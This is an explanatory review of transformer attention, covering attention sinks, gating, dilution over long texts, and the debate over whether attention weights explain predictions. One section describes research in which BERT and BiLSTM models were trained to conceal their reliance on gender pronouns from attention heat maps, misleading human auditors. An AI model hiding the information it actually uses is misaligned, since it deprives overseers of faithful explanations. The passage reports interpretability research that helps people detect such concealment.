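The one-layer theorem holds for any degree of sharpness. For example, any one-layer softmax model whose worst-case error is below some small threshold gives the first token a weight of at least 0.99 at all non-trigger positions in at least 95% of sequences.

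To see why, suppose that an ordinary token had a noticeable weight at one of the idle positions. The output there must be zero for any random content, and the values will not always cancel, so the value vectors of ordinary tokens would have to be close to zero. But a token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it, so the trigger would also receive near-zero vectors and could not output the tokens' average. Ran-Milo makes this precise with two three-token sequences that differ in one number of the middle token. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs would agree almost exactly after the proof removes the trigger's own contribution. The first token avoids this problem because the average leaves it out, so its value vector can be zero without affecting the average.

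The proof assumes that the content numbers are independent draws from a continuous distribution with bounded density, that the first token always carries the same marker, and that the model is nearly perfect even on the worst input. The model also has only a single head and no feed-forward network. For several layers, the proof shows only that when the trigger comes third or later, at least one layer very probably has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a four-layer model that Ran-Milo trained, one head gave the first token almost no weight while others had strong sinks. The theorem therefore cannot show that a particular head in a large model needs its sink.

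Ran-Milo also proved that the same task requires no sink if ReLU attention replaces softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, keeps positive ones, and divides by the number of tokens instead of by the sum of the scores. All the weights can be zero at once, so a single layer can solve the task exactly with no weight on the first token. In experiments with 16-token sequences, both trained models solved the task, but at the non-trigger positions the softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token and the ReLU model put almost none there.

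The softmax model's attention is most concentrated where it has nothing to compute. At the trigger, it has to spread its weight over all the earlier content tokens because the right answer is their average. The model is correct in both cases and the task involves no uncertainty, so the difference in entropy reflects only which operation the head performs.

### The sink weight as a gate

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink works like a volume control for the whole head. Call the sink's weight a, and suppose its value vector is zero. The head's output is then the weighted sum over the other tokens only, and their weights add up to 1 − a. Dividing each of those weights by 1 − a gives a new set that sums to one, so that

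output = (1 − a) × (average of the other tokens' values under the new weights).

The factor 1 − a is a gate on the head. For example, suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and three other tokens 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The gate is 0.05, and dividing the three smaller weights by it gives new weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These have an entropy of 1.05 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, so the head barely distinguishes between the three tokens. It is also almost switched off, because it adds only a twentieth of the weighted average of their value vectors to the residual stream. Yet the four original weights have an entropy of only 0.25 nats, which looks very decisive.

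Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and in two models that use other forms of attention. In all three, some heads' gates were consistently open while many others stayed nearly closed. Attention entropy averaged over a layer's heads can therefore be low mainly because most of the heads are idle.

Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In the model DINOv2-G, they found two groups of sinks with similar attention patterns. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which fits the no-op account. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and sent nearly the same vector to every position, which the researchers call "broadcast". Setting the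 values of the no-op sinks to zero hardly changed the model's later representations, but removing the contribution of the broadcast sinks did change them. For a broadcast sink, 1 − a is not a gate, because a large a means the head is passing on a lot of shared information. Language models may differ in how often they use sinks this way.

### Longer texts flatten attention

The gate can also be written as 1/(1 + exp(s₁ − L)), where s₁ is the sink's score and L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. L grows whenever the text gets longer, even if every new token is irrelevant. Gu and colleagues found that their measure of sinks tends to fall as texts get longer, as this formula suggests.

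A relevant token also gets less weight as the number of tokens grows. Suppose one key scores 5 and all the others score 0. The exponential of 5 is 148.4 and that of 0 is 1, so among n tokens the matching key has a weight of 148.4/(148.4 + n − 1).

| Tokens | Weight of the matching key | Entropy (nats) | Entropy as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.55 |
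| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.15 | 0.99 |

The query matches its key equally well in all four rows, and no row contains a second good match. The key would need a score of 12 to keep a weight of 0.94 among 10,000 tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the scores of n tokens all lie within a range of width δ and the temperature θ is above zero, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n. This is because the numerator is largest when the token's score is at the top of the range, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least as large as a score at the bottom would give. Every weight therefore goes to zero as n grows with δ and θ constant.

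Their main theorem shows that the scores in a transformer stay within such a range under four conditions: the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, every layer is a continuous function, the attention is softmax with a temperature above zero, and each head attends to the whole text. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors. The feed-forward layers map a bounded region to another bounded region, and attention averages vectors, which keeps the results inside the region however many vectors there are. The theorem applies to individual tokens, so a group of tokens that makes up a constant fraction of the text can still hold a large share of the weight.

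How quickly a head disperses depends on its spread, δ. Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With that spread, no token among 4,000 can have a weight above about 0.07. The largest spread in the model was 14.78, and the bound doesn't limit that head's weights until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. At ordinary lengths, the theorem therefore constrains the average head much more than the sharpest ones.

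Dispersion can sharply reduce accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, and its attention flattened as the sets grew. Flat attention may therefore correlate with wrong answers across texts of very different lengths simply because both become more common with length.

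In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed the effect up to a million tokens. They trained a small language model to search a collection of 256 documents in its prompt for the one that answers a question. The model chose the right document for 95.8% of the questions when the collection had 500 documents, and for 0.2% when it had 10,000. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total output shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore received a vector of roughly the usual size that came almost entirely from irrelevant documents.

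As the number of documents grew, the scores at first deteriorated less than the weights. With 2,500 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the highest score for 51% of the questions, although the document's share of the output had fallen to 0.19. With 10,000 documents, that figure was 8%. Dilution therefore explains only part of the loss of weight, because at the greatest lengths the heads also became much worse at distinguishing the right document from the others.

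### The scale and temperature of the scores

The spread δ depends on the lengths of the queries and keys, which training shapes. Veličković and colleagues show that δ is at most twice the product of four quantities: the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, the length of the current token's vector, and the length of the longest token vector it is compared with. If a normalisation step fixes the lengths of the token vectors just before attention, a head can become sharp only by learning large matrices.

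Without such control, an input can sharpen attention merely by having a large magnitude. *SSA* (2025) reports that, in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, such inputs make attention collapse onto one token, whether or not it is relevant. In a prompt full of numbers, the largest number may get most of the weight because its vector is long.

Many models now limit the scale of attention scores directly. One common method, QK-Norm, rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking the dot product. With vectors of 128 entries and no further learned scaling, this keeps each score between −11.3 and 11.3. Raschka lists a 30-billion-parameter model from 16 November 2026 that uses QK-Norm, and a 594-billion-parameter model from 12 November that clips the lengths of its queries and keys instead. Two models could therefore match the same words equally well but differ in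 how concentrated their attention is, because only one caps its scores.

Another remedy is to lower the temperature as the text gets longer. SSMax does this by multiplying every score by s ln n, where s is a learned number and n is the number of tokens. With s = 0.43, which Gollapudi and colleagues used as a starting value, the weight of the matching key in the table is still 0.94 among 10 tokens and rises to 0.9996 among 1,000. Ordinary attention gets flatter with length on the same raw scores. SSMax makes attention sharper with length only if the gap between the scores exceeds 1/s, here about 2.3. The dispersion theorem does not apply to SSMax because its temperature is not fixed.

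In the retrieval model, SSMax raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, close to a conventional search system's 20.2%. In the layer that Gollapudi and colleagues examined, SSMax increased the right document's share of the attention about tenfold, but only to 0.019.

Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to the head's entropy, so that flat distributions become sharper. This raised the accuracy of their maximum-finding head on 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. The gain is small partly because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score on large sets, and changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores. For the same reason, they warn that setting the temperature to zero in a trained model, which puts all the weight on the top token, would lower its accuracy. When a model's temperature depends on entropy, one can't interpret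 the entropy of its attention weights without knowing the temperature rule.

### Models that can switch a head off directly

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, they should shrink when a head has another way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by a sigmoid gate, a value between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%.

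They also tried weaker versions of the gate.

| Gate | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for every entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate value per head | 7.3% |
| Same gate values for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 36.4% |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

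The last row is the most informative because its gate has the same form as the successful one but cannot close. The sinks remained almost unchanged, as one would expect if heads use them to switch off. A gate on the value vectors has a related weakness, since it depends on the token that supplies the information and so cannot close for one receiving token while staying open for another.

Sigmoid attention removes the requirement that the weights add up to one, because it passes each score through a sigmoid separately. In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they restored the requirement by dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum, the share rose to 30.2%. In models with one billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, with a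 slightly higher prediction error. To calculate the share for unnormalised models, Gu and colleagues had to divide the weights by their sum afterwards. Calculating an entropy would require the same step, so both measures would describe proportions that the network never uses.

A third design keeps softmax but adds a learned sink score to the denominator, with no token or value attached. The tokens' weights then add up to less than one, and the remainder contributes nothing to the output. OpenAI introduced this design at large scale in its open model GPT-OSS.

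According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned sink absorbed much of the weight in some heads, while the first token remained the sink in others. The learned sink did not consistently improve results, and the final model omits it. Gollapudi and colleagues found that a learned sink also does little to reduce dilution, because a constant in the denominator cannot offset thousands of extra tokens.

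Current open models differ widely in which of these designs they use. Fu and colleagues list ordinary attention for Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen2 and 3, learned sinks for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4, and gates for Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* describes Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026, as having 16 gated attention layers and 48 layers without softmax attention. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro also gate their softmax layers. The 594-billion-parameter model from November combines gates with a sliding window that limits 40 of its 48 layers to nearby tokens.

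The sink's share of attention can also depend on how many of a model's layers attend to the full text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares ten models that take both images and text. In Gemma 4, the sink receives between 10% and 22% of the attention from the tokens of the user's question, a sixth to a third of what it receives in the other models. Gemma 4 has only seven or eight layers that attend to the full text, and its heads reach the sink only in those layers.

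The almost idle head from before shows what this does to entropy. With ordinary attention, its weights are 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.25 nats. With a learned sink, the other three tokens have weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and applying the entropy formula to them gives 0.20. With an explicit gate of 0.05, their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.05. All three heads add the same vector to the residual stream if the first token's value is zero.

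### Correcting for sinks and length

Researchers who use attention entropy to detect errors can reply that these effects are known and easy to remove. They can drop the sink, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and divide the entropy by its maximum, ln n. This helps, and in the example above it would give all three heads the same entropy.

However, dropping the sink also discards the gate. After rescaling, a head that contributes 5% of its average looks the same as one that contributes all of it, so the gate has to be recorded separately. The sink can also be hard to identify. Gu and colleagues note that full stops and line breaks can also act as sinks, and that sink positions vary between models. If the sink is of the broadcast kind, dropping it also drops information that the head passed on.

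Recalculating an entropy leaves the model unchanged, but removing the sink from a running model is riskier because softmax then redistributes the sink's weight to tokens whose values are not zero. Fesser and colleagues found that blocking attention to no-op sinks disrupted their vision models, although setting the sinks' values to zero did not. Ran-Milo expects similar problems in language models, where a head could lose its ability to do nothing or training could create a new sink elsewhere.

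Dividing the entropy by ln n corrects for text length much less than it seems to. In the table of text lengths, the corrected entropy still rises from 0.15 to 0.99 while the match between query and key stays the same. The gap between the top two scores is a better measure here because it is 5 in every row, and it can be recovered from the weights. But the gap depends on the scale of the queries and keys and on any temperature rule, so a gap of 5 may be large for one head and ordinary for another. It is safest to compare a head with itself, on texts of about the same length.

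Even a good correction for length can remove signs of real doubt about where to look. Long texts contain not only more irrelevant tokens but also more plausible alternatives, such as a second person with the same surname or an earlier version of the same figure. In a short text, seven alternatives that match the query as well as the right key does lower its weight to about 0.12, much as 990 irrelevant tokens do. Only the alternatives are a reason for doubt, but a correction based solely on the number of tokens treats both cases alike.

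## The dispute over attention as an explanation of predictions

Many people who look at attention weights care more about which words get the most weight than about how concentrated the weights are. In the 2010s, researchers often shaded each word of a text by its attention weight and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the model's prediction. In 2019, several groups tested whether attention weights could be trusted as explanations in this way, and their papers started a long dispute.

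Most of their experiments used recurrent text classifiers, which are older than transformers. The usual type, a BiLSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector called a hidden state at each word. Since the network carries information along as it reads, any hidden state can contain information about the whole text. One attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction, such as "positive review". These models have only one set of attention weights per text, so researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

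### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it accurately describes how the model made the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

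An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For similar reasons, they reject tests that compare an explanation with the words a person would have chosen. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a negative film review looks right to a reader whether or not the model used that word.

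### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they would agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights would change the predictions. They tested this on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries, and on the tasks of answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

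They compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's τ to compare how attention and each measure ranked the words. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover the averages for the different predicted classes.

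| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
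| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. The last column shows results for a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, and its weights agree with the gradient much better.

Low values of τ could partly be noise, because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order means little. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should have affected the simpler network. It should also have reduced the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, yet these two usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention. They left open the possibility that attention and the other measures agree on the few most important words.

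The permutation test shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, without changing the hidden states, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts this change was small, even when one word had a large weight before the shuffling. It was only 0.006 for one negative review in which "waste" had a high weight.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but leave the prediction almost the same. For classification, they allowed the output probabilities to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and ln 2, or about 0.69, for sets that give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In the negative review, the adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and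 the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

However, changing the weights often did change predictions that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them.

### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace reasoned that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. This assumes that a faithful explanation must be the only one that fits. But if a review contains both "dull" and "waste", either word might be enough for a negative prediction. A model that puts most of its weight on "waste" still drew mainly on that position, even though it could have reached the same result from "dull". The alternative attention weights do show that the prediction did not depend on attending to "waste". Jain and Wallace themselves noted that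 attention might give a sufficient reason without giving every reason.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) centered their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on the claim that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but thought the adversarial weights proved too little. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted weights that no trained model had produced. The search for these weights also had a lot of freedom. It started afresh for every review, and the 179 weights for an average IMDb review, one per token, only had to produce roughly the right value of a single output.

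Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class BiLSTM classifiers. They began by training models whose attention weights were all equal. On IMDb, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.902 to 0.879, and on the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one of the two news datasets it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This point weakens the original argument, because shuffling weights that a model barely needs will have little effect.

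They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot on texts about patients without diabetes, so the large adversarial differences on those texts are less impressive.

For a fairer adversary, they trained a whole new model to imitate the original model's outputs while using different attention weights. Its loss was

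(difference in outputs) − λ × (difference in attention),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, close to the maximum, while its outputs differed by only 0.022 and its F1 score was 0.905. For the same change in output, however, Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had produced larger differences in attention, so it had exaggerated how freely a real model's weights can vary.

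In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and fixed the weight of each word in advance. They compared weights from several sources by the network's F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
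| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights did better than those the simple network learned, so the original weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were usually much worse, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than equal weights. The anaemia task was an exception, partly because the adversary's attention there was closer to the original.

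This is good evidence that attention tends to pick out words that predict the label. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be a useful clue in general even if the BiLSTM relied on something else in a particular text. The adversary's weights may also be faithful to the adversary, which learned its own hidden states and may have moved the useful information to the positions it attends to. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that the existence of adversaries should worry anyone who expects attention to reveal the one true explanation.

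### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights show which hidden states matter to the final layer. They did not examine how those hidden states relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the rating that came with a review. To remove a hidden state, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one.

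Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though most of these texts had ten or fewer sentences.

They then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights ranked importance well, this should take few removals. For comparison, they also tried three separate rankings of the items, one random, one by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one by the product of weight and gradient.

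A small example shows how ranking items by weight can fail. Suppose three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their individual scores for a class are 0.5, 4 and −2. The model chooses the class if the weighted average is positive, and here it is 0.25 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.05. Removing the item with the highest weight and rescaling the other two weights raises the average to 1.6, so the decision stays the same. Removing only the second item lowers the average to −0.21 and reverses the decision. Removing items in order of weight therefore takes two removals to reverse the decision, although one is enough. Ranking by gradient puts the second item first, because the gradient reflects how much each item favours the class.

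In the experiments, attention usually did better than a random order but often much worse than the gradient. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, a component that mixes information between words or sentences before attention. In ten of these, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to one. The gradient's smaller sets show that attention had often missed a shorter explanation, though Serrano and Smith didn't treat the gradient as the true ranking.

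Many decisions changed only after most of the items were removed, even in models that attended to hundreds of words. A list of several hundred words would not be a helpful explanation, even if no shorter one were possible.

### Information that spreads before attention

The results depended heavily on the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed after fewer removals. With no encoder, decisions changed after far fewer, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by the gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern in their simpler network.

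Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why a recurrent model can be so indifferent to its attention weights. In these classifiers, the final score before it becomes a probability is

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ,

where αᵢ is the attention weight of hidden state i and cᵢ is the score that hidden state would produce alone. If the encoder has spread the evidence so widely that the individual scores are 3.0, 3.2 and 2.9, every possible set of weights gives a score between 2.9 and 3.2, and therefore a probability between 0.95 and 0.96. Shuffling the weights cannot change the decision. In one of their news classifiers, a single hidden state gave an average probability of 0.89 by itself.

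As a remedy, Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the input vector of its own word. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's F1 score by 13.4 points on a scale of 100. With the penalty, shuffling lowered it by 43.3 points, which shows that the predictions depended much more on the weights. The penalty reduced the score with unshuffled weights only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. This makes attention a better candidate for an explanation, but Tutek and Šnajder stress that it does not make attention a reliable explanation.

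### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer could also train a model to produce misleading attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* by adding a penalty of −λ ln(1 − A) to the loss, where A is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 if the forbidden words get 99% of the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%.

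Pruthi and colleagues tested BiLSTMs and BERT, an early transformer, on several tasks. In one, the models read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue, and they forbade words such as "she" and "Mr". In another task, the models identified a person's gender from pronouns. In a third, they judged a film review that was followed by an unrelated sentence, and the whole review was forbidden.

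| Model and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Normal training: accuracy, attention on forbidden words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
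| BERT, film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |

BERT's accuracy shows that it was still using the forbidden words, although its average attention to them had fallen almost to zero. An auditor might also check each head separately, so Pruthi and colleagues trained another version with a penalty on the head that attended most to the forbidden words. This worked about as well. The main failure was the BiLSTM on film reviews, which lost much of its accuracy when its attention to the forbidden words fell.

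The models used information from the pronouns despite the penalty, but in different ways. The BiLSTM could copy information about gender into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set its remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, it still identified over 99% of the genders correctly. A simpler model without an encoder could not copy information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned pronoun vectors with much larger norms, so even a tiny attention weight passed on enough information to identify the gender.

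Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the BiLSTM's occupation predictions, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions, and they rated the highlights 3.00 out of 4 for trustworthiness. With the manipulated attention, these figures were 0% and 2.67. For a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, the students also thought gender had influenced 0% of the predictions, but they rated the highlights only 1.00 because the model tended to put all its attention weight on one uninformative word.

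The study had only three participants and doesn't establish how many predictions gender influenced, so the 66% may be wrong too. But it illustrates how a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. The manipulated model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", which probably made the missing pronouns less suspicious.

### Whether sparser attention is easier to interpret

A heat map that highlights three words looks more useful than one that highlights three hundred. Alternatives to softmax such as sparsemax can highlight fewer words because they can give some a weight of exactly zero, which softmax cannot. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

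*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured how many input words influence each hidden state in BiLSTMs and transformers on three text classification tasks. It used an entropy scaled so that 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. In transformers with softmax, the average was between 0.48 and 0.76 across the tasks. With sparsemax, a sparse alternative, it was between 0.46 and 0.63 on two tasks and 0.72 on the third. Sparse attention can therefore select a few hidden states that each still mix information from many words.

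On IMDb, the correlation between attention and the importance of input words fell as Meister and colleagues made attention sparser. They suggest that the models respond to sparsity by spreading information across positions before attention. They caution that gradients, which they used to measure importance, are also imperfect, and mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help.

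In newer work, researchers are more optimistic about sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, that add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model gets the right answers with attention spread over many positions. The sparse model attends first to the digits it has to add, and in the next layer to the carried digit only if there is one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers have since fine-tuned a trained language model to make its attention sparse.

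These results are compatible with Meister and colleagues' findings because a model can have few enough connections between positions for a person to follow the computation, even if no short list of input words explains its output. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a readable pattern in the sparse version explains the original only if both solve the task in the same way.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

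*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the dispute and found that researchers in different areas often ignored one another's work. Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful to how the model reached its prediction. If very different attention weights can produce the same prediction, that is at least a warning that the weights may not be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that many people only ask for a plausible account, and two plausible accounts can easily coexist.

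Even researchers who agree on faithfulness make different assumptions about how to test it. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, two classifiers could both identify a surgeon, one from the pronouns and the other from the word "operates", and faithful explanations of the two should differ.

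Both sides had accepted the correlation test, but Bibal and colleagues describe later work by Neely and colleagues that casts doubt on it. Neely and colleagues compared several established explanation methods and found little agreement among them. If so, a low correlation with one of these methods is not a weakness specific to attention. Jain and Wallace's two measures did agree with each other better than with attention, so their result is still some evidence against attention as an explanation, but it depends on the choice of measures.

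Whether attention explains a prediction may also depend on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention weights could be replaced with little effect when a model classifies a single text. Altering the weights did much more damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, where attention also agreed better with other importance measures. Most of the experiments on recurrent models in this dispute used single-text classification, the task least favourable to attention as an explanation.

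People sometimes use the word "attention" for different things. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports a study with 180 people in which "attention based" explanations did not improve trust. The explanations were heat maps that separate methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, produced for an image network without softmax attention, so the study has no bearing on attention weights.

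Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for counterexamples has become unproductive. Any explanation simplifies what the model did, so there will always be inputs on which it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input. On that view, attention could be a fairly good explanation in a classifier without an encoder and a poor one in a BiLSTM.

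### What carries over to transformers

Transformers have the same problem, because their attention heads also mix information between positions. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing directly in transformer classifiers. More layers may make the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling the attention weights lowered the score of an ordinary one-layer BiLSTM by 13.4 points, but that of a three-layer one by only 1.4.

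The finding that training can hide a model's reliance on certain words also applies to transformers, since Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated it in BERT. A model can therefore use a word even when it gives that word little attention. The finding doesn't establish how often attention is misleading in transformers that weren't trained to hide which words they use.

The best-known results are harder to apply to large transformers, because Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith ran their main tests on other kinds of models. They shuffled, replaced or removed one set of weights, whereas a large transformer has thousands of sets for every token. The test with equal weights would probably also come out differently, because a standard transformer, unlike a BiLSTM, cannot move information between words without attention. Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the weights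 in self-attention networks significantly reduced performance.

Serrano and Smith's test would also need a new measure of success for language models. A changed decision is meaningful when a model has five or ten classes, but they note that almost anything might change the output of a model that chooses from a huge vocabulary.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also criticises the early studies for mostly concerning classifiers. It tests GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2, language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, by shifting 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Such interventions test whether attention causally influences behaviour, which a heat map cannot establish.

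*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little an averaged attention heat map can reveal about a language model. The researchers told a model not to use a particular word and compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it didn't. In the group with most of the failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so the weights in an individual head might still have differed between success and failure.

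## Attention weight, contribution and causal influence

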